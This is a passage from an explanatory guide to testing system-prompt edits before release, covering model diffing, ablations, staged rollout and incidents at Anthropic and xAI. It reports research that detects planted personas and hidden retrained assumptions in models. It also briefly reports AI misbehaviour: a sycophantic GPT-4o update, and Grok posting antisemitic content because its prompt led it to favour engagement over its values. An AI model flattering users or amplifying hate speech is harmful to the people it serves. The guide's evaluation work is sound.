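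The descriptions had an average within-context AUC of 0.94 and a cross-context AUC of 0.88. In every run, the method recovered the planted persona in at least one unrelated context, and on average it did so in 65% of them. A judge decided whether a description matched the persona, and it agreed with two of the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other.

Recovery varied widely between personas. The method recovered a wish to influence the world in 88% of unrelated contexts, support for gun rights in 46%, and opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10%. Pope and colleagues suggest that the model was reluctant to express opposition to LGBTQ rights at all. It did express support for gun rights, but mainly when the statements touched on related issues.

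These conditions made the changes easier to detect. The researchers chose the 36 personas because they were concrete, as vaguer ones do not reliably show up in free text. The instruction also told the model to speak as if the opinions were its own. In the published example, the ordinary model replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions, while the model with the persona cited the Vedas. Even descriptions that failed to name the persona had a within-context AUC of 0.90, perhaps because the missing disclaimer was enough to identify the model with the persona.

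"Be warm and brief" would be a harder test. Pope and colleagues also applied the method to three altered models, two that others had retrained and one whose internal weights they had edited themselves. The validated descriptions there had average within-context AUCs between 0.58 and 0.74. Small differences need many more answers. For an 80% chance of detecting one difference at the 5% level, the number of unseen answers is roughly

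N = 2.06 / (AUC − 0.5)².

Detecting an AUC of 0.65 takes about 92 answers, and detecting an AUC of 0.55 takes about 825. Both numbers rise when many descriptions are tested at once. The persona experiment used 80 answers per description.

A description passes the test if, as a whole, it helps a model tell the versions apart, so parts of it may still be false. Many descriptions combine several differences. If one reads "warmer, less precise about dates and more likely to promise a visit", the agency has to check the three claims separately. The researchers told the proposing model to concentrate on content more than style or formatting, but for a persona edit, the agency should ask about all three.

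In the three case studies, the model calls cost about nine cents per description, not counting the answers. Searching fifteen contexts would therefore cost the agency less than two dollars. The staff time to read the results would be the larger expense.

### How common a difference is and how reliable

Statements from a personality test are unlike the messages that most assistants receive. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of search using 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with another 500 kept for checking.

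In the first, a language model lists the differences within each pair of answers. A program groups similar differences, and the model sums up each group in one sentence. The program discards a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point the same way.

The second kind uses internal features and builds on *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025). A separate "reader" model processes the answers, and a sparse autoencoder breaks its internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. The search picks out features that are active in many more answers from one version than from the other. The method needs access only to the reader's internals, so it works on commercial models whose internals are closed.

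Jiang and colleagues tested their version on a prompt change. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of programming tasks with and without the one-line system prompt "[You are being evaluated]". The line does not mention style, but with it, the share of answers that showed structured thinking rose by 19 percentage points, and the share that gave formal definitions in an academic tone by 18.

Kempf and colleagues judge each proposed difference by two numbers. For every held-out pair, a judge says which answer shows the behaviour more, or that neither does. Then

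frequency = pairs where the judge picks an answer / all pairs,

accuracy = pairs where the judge picks the predicted version / pairs where the judge picks an answer.

Earlier work combined the two into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which can give a rare but consistent difference the same score as a common but weak one. Suppose the candidate wrongly reassures tenants in 10% of pairs and the baseline never does. The score is 0.10 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.1. Now suppose one reply in every pair is more casual, and 55% of the time it is the candidate's. The score is again 0.1, from 1 × (2 × 0.55 − 1). The agency would want to know about the first difference immediately and could probably ignore the second.

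In one experiment, the researchers compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a preview version. The model changed, so this was not a prompt edit, but the search works the same way. These are some of the differences it found:

| Proposed difference | Search | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview uses tables to organise information | Language model | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Preview uses clear headings and distinct sections | Language model | 87.4% | 70.0% |
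| Stable prefers continuous narrative | Language model | 15.6% | 84.6% |
| Preview uses more mathematical symbols and units | Internal features | 18.8% | 78.7% |

A simple count confirmed the first. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. LaTeX equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

The two searches were about equally accurate. The language model tended to describe behaviour ("uses tables"), while the internal features often pointed to symbols, such as the characters that draw a table's lines. For a persona edit, descriptions of behaviour are easier to act on, and simple counts can cover much of what the symbol features find. Both searches were less accurate on the Gemini versions, averaging 63% and 72%, than on models that researchers had deliberately retrained, where both averaged above 87%. This again suggests that subtle changes are harder to identify.

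Methods that compare models' internals need similar caution. Anthropic notes that a single comparison can turn up thousands of features, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a feature seemingly found in only one model may be a false positive.

### Differences that the messages do not bring out

In the same study, Kempf and colleagues tested a Gemma model that other researchers had retrained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither search found this assumption. Both correctly reported that the model's answers had become shorter and sometimes repetitive, but these changes were a by-product of the retraining.

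The researchers then looked for the reason. The model did assume the user was female when someone asked what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 real prompts seemed likely to bring out this assumption, and fewer than 7% of the answers to those 57 made it, with no clear difference from the original model. The behaviour was almost absent from the answers, so no method of reading them could have found it.

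How much a prompt appears to matter depends on the test questions. According to *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026), the choice of system prompt accounted for 43% of the variation in how similar answers were on school mathematics problems, where a model can explain its steps in many ways. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it accounted for less than 2%. If most of the agency's 1,500 messages are about office hours, the two prompts will look nearly identical. The agency should add messages on subjects where a change would do harm, such as deposits, emergencies and lease disputes.

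Another option is to let the searching model write its own messages. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that has ten turns to question two versions and can get up to five answers from each version per message. It is instructed to assume that the two are identical until the evidence shows otherwise. When they were identical, it seldom reported a difference.

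The researchers also planted differences with system prompts, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent reported French replies to prompts of under about 175 characters, which is nearly right. In general, it was better at finding what had changed than what triggered the change. In another test, the researchers altered the indentation of code only where the request mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the change in indentation but not that it depended on the mention of an animal.

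Those planted changes were more isolated than a real edit. The researchers added each instruction only to the prompts meant to trigger it, because its presence might have altered other answers in unknown ways. The agency's new sentence, however, will be in every conversation. Google DeepMind also tried the agent on the Gemma model with the hidden assumption, and the agent too found other differences but missed that one. It wrote its own questions, but nothing led it to ask about clothes for a wedding.

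### From a difference to a permanent case

Most of the differences that a search finds are not faults. Before classifying them, the agency checks that they also appear in replies to the 500 messages it held back. It uses code for this where possible, and otherwise staff who cannot see which prompt produced each reply. It then varies the messages to find out when each difference occurs. If the agent says "should be fine" mainly to worried tenants, a test case with a calm tenant would probably not reveal the problem. Running a version of the prompt that keeps the request for warmth but drops the word limit helps to show which half of the new sentence is responsible.

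The agency then puts each confirmed difference into one of three classes. A difference is intended if the edit was meant to produce it. It is harmless if it leaves tenants no worse off, which includes accidental improvements. It is a regression if it worsens something the agency wants to protect, even if that behaviour was not on the list of guards. The same difference can fall into different classes for different messages.

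| Difference | Class | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| More replies say "sorry" | Intended, when the tenant has a problem | Sets a limit on apologies in routine replies |
| Fewer bulleted lists | Harmless in short answers, a regression in step-by-step instructions | Adds cases that ask for every step in contesting a deduction |
| Fewer questions | A regression, if the agent no longer asks for missing details | Checks the existing slice and adds the messages that exposed the fall |
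| "Should be fine" about unchecked deadlines | A regression | Makes unfounded reassurance a seventh guarded behaviour |

Classifying a change depends on what the agency wants, so a person has to do it. A model can detect that the agent asks fewer questions, but this could spare tenants trouble or send a contractor to the wrong flat, depending on which questions the agent stopped asking.

For the new guard, the team writes several messages in which reassurance would be wrong. In one, a tenant whose deposit claim is due in two days asks whether next week will do. The reply passes if it gives the correct date and says that next week is too late. The test does not ban the phrase "should be fine", because the agent could switch to "no need to worry" and do the same harm. The team also writes messages where reassurance is right, such as one from a tenant who has paid the rent a day early and asks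 whether that is a problem.

The team checks that the baseline passes the new cases, sets a margin, and only then rewords the candidate. It also records which differences it classed as harmless and why, so that staff do not have to argue about the missing bullet points again after the next edit.

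## What a passing test suite can miss, and how releases are staged

Suppose the letting agency rewords its candidate until it passes all seven guards. In April 2026, Anthropic was in a similar position with its coding assistant, Claude Code. It released a length limit that had passed weeks of testing, then found that the limit made the assistant worse at coding.

### The Claude Code length limit

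Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, wrote more than its predecessor. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this made it better at hard problems but also increased output use. One remedy was a new line in Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls, the steps in which the model reads files or runs commands, to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail." Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

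While investigating complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line in its 20 April release, four days after adding it.

The complaints are weak evidence about the effect of the length limit, because they began in early March, before Anthropic released the limit. Anthropic also traced them to two other changes. From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code had a lower default setting for how much the model thinks. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. Neither was a prompt edit, and Anthropic had reversed or fixed both before it released the length limit.

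The 3% drop is the only published measure of the damage. Anthropic did not name the evaluation, give the number of tasks or explain whether 3% meant percentage points. Testing many prompt lines on many evaluations will produce some drops by chance, although a drop on two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic attributed the harm to the line "in combination with other prompt changes", but did not describe those changes or say whether the 25-word limit, the 100-word limit or both were responsible.

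The first round of tests could have missed the drop because none covered the affected behaviour, or because they had too few tasks. Under the assumptions used earlier for the agency, detecting a three-point drop takes about 780 cases, each run under both prompts.

### What removing one line at a time can show

For an ablation of a 40-line prompt, a team makes 40 copies that each lack a different line. It runs the suite on the full prompt and on every copy. The effect of a line on a guarded behaviour is

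effect = pass rate with the full prompt − pass rate without the line.

A negative effect means the line does harm. Running the 41 prompts once on the agency's 300 original guarded cases produces 12,300 answers.

This method can miss a line's effect because each copy still contains the other 39 lines. Suppose one line asks the agent to be brief, another sets an 80-word limit, and either is enough to make it leave out deadlines. Removing just one changes nothing, so both lines look harmless unless someone removes them together.

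Lines can also be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the agent states deadlines correctly in 92% of cases with neither of two lines, 91% with only a request for warmth, 90% with only a word limit, and 78% with both. The two separate losses add up to three points, but the real loss is 14. Statisticians call the difference an interaction:

interaction = both − only the first − only the second + neither
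= 78 − 91 − 90 + 92 = −11 points.

Removing either line from the full prompt would reveal this problem, but the team might then blame only the line it removed. If the team instead added each line separately to the old prompt, both would look nearly safe. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* warns more generally that changing one factor at a time cannot detect interactions. A 40-line prompt has 780 pairs of lines and 9,880 groups of three.

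*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* tested how an output format, a persona and an appeal to urgency affect a model when combined. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of programming problems with a plain prompt. The sum of the separate effects of a JSON format, an expert persona and moderate urgency predicted 85.4%, but with all three the model solved 73.2%, which was 12.2 points below the prediction and about the same as with the plain prompt. All eight combinations of three constraints scored below their predictions on this model. On the two GPT-4.1 models, the combinations scored slightly above their predictions on average.

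The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the study collected only one answer per problem for each prompt, on 164 problems. Each forecast is the sum of three single-constraint scores minus twice the plain prompt's score, so if the plain prompt scored three points too low by chance, all eight forecasts would be six points too high.

### Changing several lines at once

A full factorial design tests every combination of the lines under study. Five lines have 32 combinations, which is manageable, but ten have 1,024. A fractional design tests a chosen subset. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used one to study five optional features in the training of small language models, and the same plan works for five lines of a prompt:

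1. Write +1 for a line that is present and −1 for a line that is absent.
2. Keep only the combinations where the five numbers multiply to +1. These are the 16 prompts with one, three or all five of the lines.
3. To find the effect of a line, compare the average score of the eight prompts that contain it with the average of the eight that do not.
4. To find the interaction of two lines, compare the prompts where both are present or both absent with the prompts where only one is present.

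The design is efficient because every answer contributes to every estimate. However, the team can't separate the interaction of any two lines from the joint effect of the other three, so it has to assume that three-line effects are small. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) describes a version that draws the combinations at random.

A different design can screen the whole prompt. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, studied experiments that switch on a fixed number of components in each run, and applied them to parts of a prompt. Their aim is for every component to appear equally often, and every pair to appear together equally often. The same arithmetic applies to switching lines off. With n prompts that each drop k of p lines, the averages are

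times each line is missing = nk / p
times each pair is missing together = nk(k − 1) / (p(p − 1)).

If each test version of a 40-line prompt omits four lines, 130 versions are enough to omit every line 13 times and every pair of lines once. Because two other lines are missing whenever a pair is omitted, a single result can help identify pairs to test again but can't prove that a pair interacts.

The agency can test one new sentence with 16 prompts instead of 130. These cover five lines: the two halves of the new sentence and the three existing lines most likely to compete with it, such as those on length, apologies and asking for missing details.

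### Why nobody can state a percentage of coverage

Programmers often report code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests run. A conversation doesn't have a countable number of branches, but the agency could report that its cases cover 36 of the prompt's 40 lines, or 18 of the 20 most common topics in last month's messages. The agency wrote both of those lists, and a fault that is on neither would leave both figures unchanged.

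Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, built a small regression suite for language models and acknowledged that it "lacks principled coverage guarantees". They contrast it with methods from ordinary software such as mutation testing, in which programmers plant faults and count how many the tests catch. The agency could do the same with its prompt by making 20 copies and adding a different bad line to each, such as "Don't worry tenants with dates". If the suite fails 17 of the copies, it catches 85% of the planted faults, but real faults may be subtler.

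If a team tests randomly chosen messages and finds no failures, it can put an upper limit on the failure rate for similar messages, but only for failures that the checks can recognise. Searching for unexpected differences lets the team notice more, but this also depends on which messages it runs.

The Claude Code team also reports incomplete coverage. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt change had improved the product. Cat Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence." The team ranks users' complaints and writes evaluations for them one by one, which Wu said results in "not 100% coverage". Users complain, for example, when Claude Code tells them to go to sleep, or stops after two of five parts to ask whether it should continue.

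### Behaviour that the prompt never asked for

Tenants rely on some behaviour that is not in the prompt. The agent may reply in the tenant's own language, or put the most urgent point first, only because the model does so by default. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how dependable these defaults are.

The study collected 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements for its task. A script or a language model then checked the answers against all 20. The language-model checks agreed with human judgement 95.6% of the time on average.

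Leaving a requirement out lowered compliance by 22.6 points on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the models still met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements, at 70.7%, and fell to 22.9% for requirements that applied only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The agency's unstated conditional rules, such as mentioning a deadline that a tenant didn't ask about, are probably the ones the model follows least reliably.

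Unstated requirements were also less stable. When developers updated their models, compliance with 5.9% of these requirements fell by more than 20 points, almost twice the share for stated requirements. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim.

The paper's abstract applies the doubling to changes of prompt as well as model. For prompts, Yang and colleagues measured how much compliance varied between prompts that stated different requirements, and found that it varied more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones. This supports the same concern, because changing some lines altered behaviour that no line mentioned. However, they did not measure how often editing a working prompt caused a regression.

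Putting every requirement in the prompt is not a good solution. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt contained only one, but with 19 in the prompt, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. A program that searched for the best subset of requirements to include raised average compliance by 3.8% and shortened prompts by more than 40%.

The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones seem to need fewer instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". It kept the full prompt for older models. The shorter prompt makes tests more important, because more of the assistant's behaviour depends on the model's defaults, which may differ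 in a later model. A team that deletes a line because the model behaves well without it should keep that line's test cases.

### Rare users, long conversations and changing models

A random sample of messages can miss rare kinds of users as well as emergencies. The agency can write test cases for the groups it thinks of, such as tenants who use a translation app, but it will discover others only after release.

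The test suite can also miss problems that appear only in long conversations. In the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, personas faded and refusals changed over more than 100 rounds, while the agency's scripted conversations last only a few turns. The edit could also make conversations longer, because tenants will ask more follow-up questions if shorter replies leave out details. More conversations would then reach lengths that the agency hasn't tested. Replaying old conversations can't reveal this, because their length is fixed.

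The model can also change while the prompt stays the same. The company hosting it may alter the model, its safety filters or its servers without changing the name customers use. Chishti and colleagues cite a finding by Chen and colleagues that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023.

Chishti and colleagues also ran a small test of their own, entering 25 prompts by hand into Anthropic's chat website, three to five times each, to compare seven Claude models. Tasks that required structured output changed most between models. In one case, a database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suggest that the service changed without notice, but other explanations are possible. Some of their prompts passed on one run and failed on another, and the website does not show an exact model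 version.

The agency can guard against this by using a dated model version, if its supplier offers one, and by rerunning the unchanged baseline every week. If the baseline's scores move, a prompt edit is not the cause. The agency should also rerun the baseline alongside each new candidate, because the old scores may come from a model that has since changed.

### When the live prompt is not the tested prompt

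In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. According to a copy of a statement by its developer, xAI, on the page *groks instructies*, the company had a process for testing Grok's system prompt and tools together before release, against the range of personas on X. But the prompt that went live contained unintended text.

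At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that ran before messages reached the model. The update unexpectedly added old instructions to the prompt. The model did not change. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning, and xAI switched the bot off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

xAI then used ablations to find the cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines xAI blamed. One was a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

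The last two lines would look ordinary in many personas. Their effect depended on the posts Grok was answering, and possibly on the other lines. xAI published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much harm each line did alone.

Two months earlier, Grok had brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised prompt edit and promised reviews. It also began publishing Grok's prompts, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Neither measure would necessarily have prevented the July failure, which came from a code change. Willison found that the line about offending people was not in the published prompt history, which xAI updated by hand.

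A team can catch this kind of fault by checking the text that actually reaches the model. Just before sending each prompt, the agency's software could compute a hash (a short code that changes if any character changes) of the fixed part and raise an alarm if it differs from the tested version's hash. Parts that vary, such as the tenant's name and lease, need separate checks and can also introduce conflicts. Anthropic found single Claude Code requests with conflicting instructions about code comments, because the system prompt, the user's request and other sources had each supplied some of the text.

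### How a staged release works

A staged release gives a change to a few people before everyone else, and keeps the old version ready to restore. The agency could let its staff use the candidate for a week, then give it to 5% of tenants for two weeks, then to half of them, and finally to all.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the public version | Annoying habits, and faults that exist only in the public version | Problems for people unlike the staff |
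| A small share of users | Common failures on real messages | Rare failures and small losses of quality |
| A waiting period | Faults that need a long conversation or a returning user | Harm that appears after the wait |
| Monitoring | Shifts in anything the team logs, such as reply length or transfers to staff | Wrong answers that look normal |
| User reports | Faults that nobody thought to measure | Faults that users can't recognise |

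The small-share stage can also serve as a live experiment, or A/B test. The agency randomly assigns each tenant, rather than each message, to the baseline or the candidate, so that nobody encounters two personas in one conversation. Because both groups use the service at the same time, a change in the model or a cold week with many broken boilers affects both.

A live experiment can measure results that no stored test can, such as whether tenants have to write again about the same problem. But the choice of measure still matters, since the sycophantic GPT-4o update had good A/B results. For the agency, a two-week trial may also end too soon to detect the worst harm, because a tenant with 90 days to contest a deduction may not discover a missed deadline until long afterward.

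Small stages are also slow to produce evidence. Suppose the agency has 1,000 conversations a day, of which 50 use the candidate, and a tenth of those concern deadlines. If the candidate raises the failure rate on deadlines from 10% to 20%, the agency needs about 130 deadline conversations, or 26 days, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If one message in 500 is an emergency, the candidate would handle one every ten days. If it got 2% of them wrong, the first failure would take well over a year on average to appear. The agency therefore has to test emergencies before release, because the trial will produce almost no evidence about them.

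Anthropic found early complaints about Claude Code hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Its three changes affected different users at different times, so the decline looked broad and inconsistent. The length limit was released on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so users who switched to that model could not tell which of the two had caused the decline. Releasing one change at a time, and recording who received it and when, makes reports easier to trace to a cause.

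### What Anthropic committed to

After the Claude Code case, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the assistant's system prompt. It also promised to continue its ablations, make prompt changes easier to review, and apply instructions meant for one model to that model only. Changes that might make the assistant less capable would go through waiting periods, broader evaluations and gradual release. More Anthropic staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code.

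In July 2026, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that a named owner must approve any change to the system prompt. Wu said that new features go first to Anthropic's staff and some early customers. The features reach the public only if enough of these people keep using them.

Of the commitments, broader evaluations relate most clearly to the length limit, since such evaluations found the drop. Having staff use the public version addresses the reasoning bug more directly, because an internal experiment had made that bug harder to reproduce. But this would not have been enough on its own, because another change hid the bug in most sessions, including when staff tested public versions.

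Gradual release might have limited the damage without revealing its cause. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 tasks in each group, by the earlier calculation for unpaired cases. A service of its size could collect that many quickly, but it would need a reliable way to tell which tasks had succeeded.

### Rolling back

A rollback, which restores the old prompt, works best if the team sets the conditions for it in advance. The agency might roll back after a single mishandled emergency, or if transfers to staff rise by more than a fixed amount. A rollback is usually quick, but it doesn't withdraw a promise of compensation or correct a wrong date already sent to a tenant. Open conversations also still contain the new persona's replies, which the model may continue to imitate.

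The team should check that the rollback has taken effect. For the agency, the same hash that detects an untested prompt would show which prompt is live. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a user who said that brevity instructions were still in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. InfoQ presented this as confirmed, but it rests on one user's account. The user also wrote a workaround that improved the results. InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's finding that the length limit had lowered quality, but the evidence is weak because the workaround countered five habits at once.

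### The cost of slower fixes

Each stage delays improvements as well as mistakes. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the harm it is likely to prevent and the harm that the old prompt does in the meantime:

wait if p × L > c × d,

where p is the chance that the edit has a serious fault the tests missed, L is the harm that a staged release would prevent if it does, c is the daily cost of keeping the old prompt and d is the delay in days.

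Suppose the agency puts p at 10% for the new persona line and estimates that such a fault would harm 40 tenants in a full release before anyone noticed, but only two in a 5% trial. The trial would then spare 3.8 tenants on average, but about 13,300 conversations over two weeks would remain colder and longer than they could be. The formula doesn't specify how many chilly replies equal one lost deposit claim, but most people would probably wait.

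The answer changes if the gas emergency number in the prompt is out of date. With two emergencies a day, about 27 tenants would get the wrong number during a two-week trial. The agency should correct the number immediately and change nothing else in that release. It should run the emergency cases and a few basic checks before release, and the full suite afterwards.

Slow releases can also make testing harder. If every edit takes a month, staff will be tempted to combine several in one release, and then nobody can tell which edit caused a problem. The agency can avoid this by using the full process for changes to tone and a shorter one for narrow corrections. One person should be able to decide alone to return to the previous prompt, but the agency should rerun the suite if the model has changed since that prompt last passed.
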